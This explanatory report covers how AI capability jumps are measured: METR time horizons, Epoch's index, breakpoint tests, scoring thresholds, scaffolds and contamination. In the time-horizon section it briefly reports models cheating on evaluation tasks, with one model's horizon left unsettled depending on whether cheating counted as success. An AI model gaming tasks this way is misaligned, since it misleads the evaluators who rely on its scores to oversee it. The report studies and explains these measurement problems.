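The nonprofit evaluator METR uses a unit that people can picture, the *time horizon*, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time the task takes skilled people.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark automatically. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the version of the task set in use for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. Typically about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks,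 METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, the model attempts every task six times, in a scaffold that lets it use tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first adjust the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks, then check the runs for cheating and for limits that were too tight for the model to work.

METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people time t:

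log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the curve crosses 50%, where log₂(t) equals α/β. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve but is always shorter. If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is eight hours, the 80% horizon is about 97 minutes.

This is nearly the same equation as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. But Epoch AI infers difficulty from how AI models perform, whereas METR mostly measures it by timing people on the tasks.

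The size of a jump can depend on whether it is measured by the 50% or the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, shows the 50% horizon growing about 2.4-fold, from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6. In the same runs, the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold, from 49 minutes to 70. The newer model improved much more on tasks at the edge of its ability than on those it could already do fairly reliably, though the error ranges are wide and the contrast may be partly noise.

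A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person. Their success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time without knowing the project.

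### Why the chart uses a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as from eight to sixteen. METR uses such an axis because time horizons have grown exponentially. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a jump in level appears as a point well above that line.

Nearly every new record would look like a jump if horizons were plotted in plain hours. Lewis points out that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a larger gain in minutes than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that one update brought more progress than everything before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also takes logarithms of the horizons before analysing them.

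On the logarithmic scale, METR's measure and the ECI mostly agree. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure of 129 days for models since 2023. If Lewis is right, this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because METR's suite also combines older, simpler tests with newer ones that may be steeper. Both measures could then have sped up in 2024 for the same artificial reason.

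Equal multiples don't necessarily represent equal increases in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI models, fitting a curve that could bend instead of a straight line in log₂(t). They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gained tenfold. This mainly affects older models, as the best have long passed 30 minutes.

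### Errors in the human times

The human times could be wrong in ways that affect every model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

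If all the human times are too long by the same factor, the trend line and the new model's point move up together. The distance between them stays the same, so the error doesn't affect whether a jump is visible. An error that grows with task length is more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the longest tasks would appear shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

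### What happens when long tasks run out

To estimate the 50% point accurately, METR needs many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. By early 2026 the suite had few of the second kind left, with only five of its 228 tasks taking people 16 hours or more. For a model that succeeds at most tasks, the estimate depends on those few hard tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve, so small changes in the results can move it a long way. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

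For example, METR's data file puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 between 5.3 and 60.6 hours with 95% confidence. The upper bound is more than eleven times the lower, a difference of three and a half doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at 129 days per doubling. A six-month jump would fit easily within that range. A comparison between two models should be somewhat more precise than their separate ranges suggest, because both attempt the same tasks and share some of the error. Even so, METR added a notice to its page on May 8, 2026, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

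Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. According to Metavert, METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

A longer set of tasks helps, but changing the test can itself create a jump or hide one. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it didn't retest the models from before 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) joins their old results to the new ones and finds the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. That checks only the slope over the whole period, so a reader comparing two particular models should still make sure both horizons come from the same version of the test.

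### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its next major revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

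The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, names GPT-6 Astra among these models and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) for the length of task that models can finish. At that pace, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at METR's earlier estimate of 129 days. The new figure is within METR's error range of 104 to 158 days, so the two estimates are compatible with no change of pace.

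The longer tasks let METR measure models that were too capable for the old suite. But the human times for these tasks are estimates, and timing several people on each week-long task is expensive. As the scale extends to longer tasks, it is likely to depend more on judgment about how long a task would take.

Results were much weaker on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on automatically scored tasks is therefore weak evidence about research planning or other work without a clear right answer. If every model scores zero on the design task, the task can't show whether the newest one came closer to succeeding, just as FrontierMath couldn't distinguish between the weaker models of 2024.

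### Averages and votes

The Artificial Analysis index, which the previous section used to compare GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, is simpler than the ECI. It is a weighted average of results from a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis runs the tests on every model itself, so readers don't have to worry that a lab left out its worst scores or used a better scaffold for its newest model. The company also tests new models quickly, so the index is often the first independent score after a launch.

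But averaging benchmarks doesn't remove their floors and ceilings. In an equal average of the benchmarks of difficulty 120 and 145 from the earlier example, the score rises from 86.4 to 94.0 as capability goes from 150 to 155, a gain of 7.6 points. The next five points of capability add 3.6, and the five after that add 1.5, so steady progress looks as if it is slowing down. Adding harder tests fixes this, but scores from the new edition aren't comparable with scores from the old one. A nine-point gain on such an index can show that a model is better, but to call it a jump a reader needs a series of scores from one edition and some idea of how close the tests are to saturation. The choice of weights also matters, because a lab that is strong in coding benefits from an edition with more coding.

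Preference rankings use no answer key. On sites such as ArenaAI, people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Lewis points out that Elo ratings are the previous section's Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, whether the ratings are 1,200 and 1,300 or 1,500 and 1,600. This makes the ratings a true interval scale for winning votes, and they have no maximum. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

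Winning more votes isn't the same as being more capable. Lewis gives the example of chess. The best programs never lose to people, so their superiority would be infinite by this measure, though few would say they are infinitely better at chess. Voters can also reward tone or length, and they can judge only what they understand. If most of them ask short everyday questions that the old and new models both answer well, a new model that is far better at week-long programming projects may barely rise in the ranking. A preference ranking is good evidence for a claim that users much prefer a new model to the old one, but not for claims about its hacking or research ability.

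### One gain on several scales

A rise in capability from 150 to 155 on the ECI would look quite different depending on the scale a lab used in its launch post. The benchmark figures below again assume a steepness of 0.2.

| Scale | How the gain appears | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 5 points, or about four months of progress | Few hard tests; later revisions |
| 50% time horizon | About one doubling | Few long tasks; cheating |
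| Benchmark of difficulty 145 | 73% to 88% | Covers one skill |
| Benchmark of difficulty 120 | 99.8% to 99.9% | Saturation |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 86 to 94 | Choice of tests and weights |
| Preference ranking | No fixed conversion | Voters' tastes and questions |

After about four months of ordinary progress, a lab could truthfully announce that its new model "doubles" the length of task it can handle, or that it "cuts errors by more than half" on the benchmark of difficulty 145 (from 27% to 12%). Either claim would sound like a sudden jump. Labs also have measures that outsiders rarely see, such as pretraining loss (a model's average error in predicting text), but these are also hard to convert into capability.

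Converting a gain into months only partly removes the dependence on scale, because the conversion requires extending a trend line, and a line that is straight on one scale may be curved on another. The time competitors take to match a model doesn't depend on the scale, because measuring it requires only the order of the scores, which Lewis accepts that benchmarks get roughly right. However, this measures a lab's lead over its rivals, not a departure from its own trend, and nobody can calculate it on launch day.

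## Testing whether a release departs from the trend

With a series of scores on one scale, a reader can test a launch claim for a level jump or an acceleration. To test for a level jump, the reader can extend the old trend line to the new model's release date and measure how far above it the model scores. To test for an acceleration, the reader can check whether two lines with different slopes, joined at some date, fit the series better than one line. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty comes from how few models set a record.

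### Level jumps: distance above the old line

The test for a level jump has four steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the record scores that came before the new model. (Including the new model would pull the line towards it.)
2. Read off the line's value on the release date.
3. Subtract that value from the model's actual score. The difference is the *residual*.
4. Compare the residual with the combined uncertainty of the numbers behind it.

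In a hypothetical case, the trend is 15 points a year and the last record-setting model scored 150, exactly on the trend line. A new model released 60 days later scores 156. At the trend rate, the score would have risen about 2.5 points in that time, so the residual is about 3.5 points, or nearly three months of progress.

Each score has an error bar of about 3 points either way, which is typical of the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference between two scores has an error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The residual is smaller than that, so the result doesn't establish a jump. It doesn't rule one out either, because the model could be anywhere from half a month behind the trend to six months ahead of it. To exceed the trend by more than 4.2 points after 60 days, the model would have had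 to gain about 6.7 points.

How far a new model scores above the trend line also depends on where the previous record-setter was. If that model had been 2 points below the line, the same 6-point gain would put the new one only 1.5 points above it. This is why the test fits a line instead of just subtracting one score from the next.

Epoch AI publishes a working version of the test, a band that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. The group draws the band by fitting the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. On June 9, 2026, the line was at 162.0 and the band ran from 158.9 to 166.9. To land above the band, a model released that day had to score about five points above the line, or more than four months ahead of the trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5.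 All 13 reasoning models that set records from September 2024 onwards are inside the band, but this is less impressive because Epoch AI drew the band from those same models.

The test also works on a single benchmark if the percentages are first converted to log-odds, which straightens the S-shaped curve. *How good is Mythos?*, a 2026 blog post, does this for several hacking benchmarks, refits each line on resampled data and pools the results. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1.4 months ahead of the trend, but the range is wide even after pooling, with a 90th percentile of 4.8 months.

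### Accelerations: two joined lines

The usual model for an acceleration is a line with one bend:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time and τ is the date of the bend, or *breakpoint*. Before τ, the last term is zero and the score rises at rate b. After τ, it rises at rate b + c, so the slope ratio is (b + c) / b. The two segments always meet at τ, so the formula cannot represent a jump in level. If one occurred, the fit will represent it as a steeper slope after τ.

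A bent line can never fit worse than a straight one, because setting c to zero gives the straight line back. Analysts therefore use scores that penalise extra parameters. The two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L
BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of data points. A lower value is better.

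Analysts *bootstrap* the slope ratio to get an interval for it. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with some points repeated and others missing, then refit the whole model, including the breakpoint. They repeat this many times, and the middle 90% of the resulting ratios is the 90% interval.

### Epoch AI's evidence for a 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI ran this procedure on 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 that beat every earlier model as frontier points. It then tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and chose the one that gave the smallest squared error.

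| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |
| Slope before | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

A single straight line had an AIC of 48.8 and a BIC of 50.4, while a bent line made of two segments had an AIC of 43.6 and a BIC of 47.0. Lower scores are better on both measures, and the AIC gap corresponds to a relative likelihood of about 13.5 in favour of the bent line. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

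This is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about when or by how much. The interval for the date covers 17 months, and the interval for the ratio runs from a modest speed-up to a tripling. The factor of 13.5 is somewhat too high, because AIC is biased towards complicated models when data are scarce. With 17 data points, and Epoch AI's count of two parameters for the simpler model and four for the other, the standard small-sample correction reduces the factor to about 4.

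Epoch AI also notes that it didn't compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth. Two joined segments can follow a gentle curve more closely than one straight line, so the bent line may fit better even if nothing in particular happened in April 2024. In a summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, its researchers also say that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows.

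### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI revisited the question with eight candidate curves, including the exponential it had previously left out. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

This time the group judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This helps avoid choosing a curve that fits past data closely but predicts later data poorly.

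Three of the four measures accelerated. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and to other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, which in this report's terms is both a level jump and an acceleration. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a growth rate.

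Unlike the other three measures, WeirdML V2 showed a trend that a single straight line predicted best. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't focused their recent training on work under such limits. Alternatively, there may be too little data to show a break, since the results cover only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and labs can train on the results. The study therefore supports an acceleration in those fields, but it doesn't show whether progress was as fast on work that is harder to mark.

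Epoch AI's update, using data from September 1, 2026, separates the jump in level from the change in slope on the ECI. On September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the other models' rate. The slope ratio is about 2.2, higher than the earlier 1.85, partly because this analysis starts in 2023 and finds a slower early trend. The choice of baseline can therefore change the ratio even when the recent data are undisputed.

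The first test puts the best breakpoint in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was public. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same mismatch in time horizons. A reader who had worked with such regressions warned that the position of the breakpoint is rarely stable. The post's author then repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the points and recorded where the breakpoint fell. The median was late April 2024 and half the results fell within about ten weeks, but the 5th percentile was the start of 2023. Epoch AI, also fitting time horizons, put the breakpoint in October 2024. Because the estimated date varies this much, a breakpoint is poor evidence about what caused an acceleration.

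### Where the tests go wrong

Searching for a breakpoint after seeing the data makes false alarms likely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated progress at a constant rate and tested a detector that flags an acceleration when the slope after a breakpoint is more than twice the slope before it. The detector raised false alarms in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. The researchers recommend using the method to prompt further investigation. On real scores, the detector found that the slope increased by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. This was just below the threshold, so the detector would have missed the acceleration that Epoch AI now reports.

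Placing the break at the previous release is worse still, because only one model then determines the late slope and the line can pass exactly through it. In the invented case, 6 points in 60 days is a rate of 36.5 points a year, which gives a slope ratio of 2.4. This apparent acceleration comes from the same 3.5-point residual that failed the first test. Within the error bars, the ratio could be anything from 0.7 to about 4. If the lab had released the same model a month later, the ratio would have been 1.6. Anthropic tried breaks at each of the three releases before Claude Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

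Using only record-setting models causes several problems. A model can set a record through a lucky score, and luck inflates the top score more as the number of models grows. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (161.6) just missed Fable 5's record of 162.5. Neither counts towards the trend, even though the gaps are well within the error bars. A list of records also doesn't show stalls. By September 1, no model had beaten Fable 5's score, while the trend line had climbed to 165.2.

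More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. To check for this, the Epoch AI study repeated its analysis with the best score available on each day, with a smoothed version of those scores, and with three labs' main numbered releases. Its broad conclusions held each time.

A lab can also depart from its own trend by catching up with everyone else. Take the eight models that successively became Anthropic's best on the public index, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. A line through them rises about 14 points a year, like the line for the whole field, but by June 2026 it was four points lower. Fable 5 landed 4.5 points above Anthropic's line, nearly four months ahead, when the earlier models had typically strayed by only 1.4 points. It was just 0.5 points above the field's line. So it was a level jump for Anthropic and an ordinary step for the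 industry. (The index doesn't list Mythos Preview, so some of this catching up probably happened earlier than it appears.)

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), raised the same possibility about Mythos Preview, noting that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI. A lab's own trend is the right comparison for a claim about how fast that lab is improving, but a claim about AI progress in general needs the trend for the whole field.

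### The walk-forward check

An analyst can judge an apparent break by checking how often the same test would have found one at earlier releases. In a *walk-forward* check, the analyst takes each earlier release, excludes all later data, and tests that model as if it were new. If every earlier release also looked like a break, a break at the latest one does not set it apart.

Anthropic applied this check to Mythos Preview by recalculating its whole index as of each past release date, using only the results available at the time. This is stricter than cutting off the current series at each date, because older models' current scores also reflect later test results. The system card describes the method but gives no figures from it.

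Epoch AI's public scores allow a simpler version of the test. In the table below, the "earlier line" runs through all the reasoning models that had already set records by that date. The last column shows the rate of progress since the previous record, divided by the slope of that line.

| Record-setter | Days since last record | Gain in points | Distance from earlier line | Latest rate ÷ earlier rate |
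|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.3 | −2.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.0 | +1.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.3 | +1.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | +2.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 | +0.7 | 0.4 |

The ratio in the last column is nearly useless for detecting a departure from the trend. Progress appeared to more than double twice in eight releases, though both models were little more than a point above the line, so the invented model's ratio of 2.4 would not be unusual. The residuals are much steadier. The largest, for GPT-5.5 Pro, equals about two months of progress, so a residual of five points would stand out from this record, while a high ratio wouldn't.

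The table uses scores as they stood in September 2026, so it can't show how each model looked on the data available at its release. It also covers only eight releases. Even with a well-made 90% band, a model that follows the trend has a one-in-twenty chance of landing above the top edge, and the chance that at least one of eight does is about one in three.

### How many later releases it takes

Whether a release is a level jump or the start of an acceleration only becomes clear with later releases. The gap to the old trend line stays the same after a level jump and keeps growing during an acceleration. The gap can also shrink. Todd suggests a lab might make an unusually large increase in training compute that it can't repeat. This would bring future progress forward, and the next few models would then drift back towards the trend.

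The time needed to tell whether the trend has accelerated depends on the error bars and the size of the acceleration. Suppose the invented model really was above the line, and the trend is either still 15 points a year or has doubled to 30. The gap between the two trends would exceed the combined error of 4.2 points after about three and a half months. A lab that releases a frontier model every three months would need two more releases, because the first would come slightly too early. If the pace had risen by only half, the wait would be almost seven months, or three releases. These are minimums, since they ignore uncertainty in the old line and the chance of one odd result.

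Todd named the next one or two big releases as an indicator to watch, which is about enough to detect a large acceleration but too few to detect a small one. Data from the whole field can give an answer sooner, but quick detection in the simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* depended on moderate noise and on every model accelerating. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. It was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated, which is closer to what happens when one lab pulls ahead.

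Not every later release helps show whether a jump has lasted. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and its system card, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, applies the residual test to both. The trend through eight earlier models rose 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's index. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 above. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it didn't advance Anthropic's frontier and has no effect on the slope ratio, but someone who counts it as the next release could conclude that the jump had already faded. Readers should decide which future models will count before the scores come out, so that they don't choose whichever reading suits them.

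## How tests and reporting choices can create or hide a jump

The tests for a level jump or an acceleration take each model's score as given. But a small improvement in a model can raise its score a lot, and so can changes unrelated to the model.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many benchmarks give full marks for a perfect result and zero for anything else. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If its reliability rises to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. Its score has tripled, although its average number of mistakes per 20 steps has only fallen from two to one.

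The same improvement looks bigger on longer tasks:

| Steps in the task | Success at 90% per step | Success at 95% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 15 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this arithmetic to work out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a chosen level s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

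length = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate, the task length a model can handle is about 7 steps when its per-step accuracy is 90% and 14 when it is 95%. The length also doubles, from 69 steps to 138, when per-step accuracy goes from 99% to 99.5%. Time horizons can therefore keep doubling while the gains in per-step accuracy become too small to notice on a test of short questions.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that the model never corrects a mistake, but neither assumption is quite true. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then told them which numbers to add to a running total, so the task needed no planning. The open model Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models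 didn't have this problem, so a lab that adds reasoning to its models may see a bigger gain on long tasks than the formula predicts.

If compounding causes a large gain, the gain should be smaller on shorter tasks and much smaller when the scorer gives credit for each correct step. Readers can't check either prediction if a lab publishes only the overall success rate on its longest tasks.

### The debate over emergent abilities

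Researchers have argued about this effect since 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when their scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion.

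Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might partly explain the jumps. On six tasks, they found that small models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answer even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because scores also rose suddenly on multiple-choice tests, where a model can't lose marks for one wrong digit in a long answer.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule explained most of the apparent jumps in ability. The paper assumed that a model's chance of getting one token right (a token is a small piece of text, such as a digit) rises smoothly with its size. The chance of getting all L tokens right is that probability to the power of L, which stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply, while the expected number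 of wrong tokens falls smoothly.

To test the idea, they scored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. The models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when each answer was marked right or wrong, but they improved smoothly when the researchers counted how many tokens were wrong. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right. A short test easily misses these successes. A model with the table's 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 tasks.

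Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the claimed examples of emergent abilities. Two of its 39 preferred scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified. One rule requires an exact match, and the other gives a mark only if the model's most probable option is correct. The second rule explains the jumps on multiple-choice tasks, because a model that assigns 24% probability to the right option and 26% to a wrong one scores zero, but a tiny shift between the two earns it full marks. When the researchers rescored LaMDA with a rule based on the probability itself, its sudden gains disappeared. They also deliberately made small image-processing networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

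This is strong evidence that many of the published jumps came from the scoring, but not that all of them did. Wei's blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to such criticism, shows a task, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, on which the smooth measure also bends sharply. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that some discontinuities remain even with one-step predictions or continuous measures.

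Luck in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained many small models on addition, changing only the random starting conditions. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do longer sums and one that couldn't. If a small model lands in the weaker group and the next size up lands in the stronger one, the result looks like a breakthrough. A lab that trains its largest model only once can't tell whether a jump came from luck.

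### Thresholds that matter to users

Wei's main reply is that people often want exact answers. If someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, 37 is no more useful than a wilder guess. The same goes for a browser attack that fails at the last step, so the Firefox exploit test in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card deserves attention even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

I think of the two sides as answering different questions, and a reader checking a launch claim needs both answers.

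A model whose success rate on a 20-step job rises from 12% to 36% has become far more useful, and its maker can fairly say so. But the tripling isn't evidence that research sped up, because it can result from halving the error rate on each step, which may have taken as long as earlier halvings did.

Smooth measures would be more valuable if they could predict when a threshold was coming. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could, and called it an open question. Snell, Wallace and colleagues later made some progress in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller model size. By varying the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

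Extrapolating directly from scores is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear law in only 39% of cases. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still predict the important steps. They used this measure to forecast scores later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of other methods. But the method requires the model's probabilities for each token, so outsiders usually can't apply it to a lab's unreleased model.

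### More tokens, more attempts or a better scaffold

A lab can raise a score without changing the model by letting it reason for longer, make more attempts or use better tools. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task would score about 30% with one attempt per task, but about 83% if a task counts as solved when any of five independent attempts works. Changing the scaffold, the software that runs the model, can have as large an effect. On one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code run 190 times faster, and 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold. If the second figure had come from the next model, capability would have seemed to double.

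The best-known case is OpenAI's o3, which the company previewed in December 2024 with results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. GPT-4o had reached only 5%, so ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, called o3's scores a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and ARC Prize tested it again and reported the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

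| Model | Setting | Score on the 100 semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |

The top score took about 172 times as much compute as the one below it. The released o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat and products, and users couldn't give it as much compute as the preview had. So the December scores were real, but nobody could buy the system that achieved them. The advance was also real, since even 53% was far above GPT-4o's score, and ARC Prize noted that ordinary systems reasoning in a single chain reached about 30% at most.

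There was a similar gap on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a score of over 25% for o3 in December 2024, but Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that the released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's test may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power, or a different selection of problems (180 against 290).

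An inflated score can also hide the next jump. Epoch AI measured o3 at 10% on FrontierMath and later measured GPT-5 at 25%. That improvement disappears if GPT-5's score is instead compared with OpenAI's figure for o3 from eight months earlier, which was about the same.

The same problem returned in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World* that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard test software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Many outlets, including TNW, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard software. With the adapter but no reasoning, Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best result without the adapter.

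A like-for-like comparison in the standard software still shows a very large gain, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Astra's lead over Sol was much more ordinary on Epoch AI's broader index. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives scores of 166 for Astra and 162 for Sol, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

Generic and model-specific test setups each have advantages. OpenAI explains that ARC Prize chose a generic setup to expose models' weaknesses and make comparisons fairer, whereas commercial developers adapt their software to each model. The adapted setup is closer to what customers use. ARC Prize now reports the two sets of results separately and labels them. To judge a claimed jump, readers need to know whether the lab also tested the old model with the new setup.

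### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can score well by remembering them. This can create a jump if only the new model saw the questions. If both models saw them, both scores may be pushed towards the maximum, which can hide a jump. This second effect may be why Astra's lead over Sol looked much smaller on ExploitBench's older software flaws than on its recent ones.

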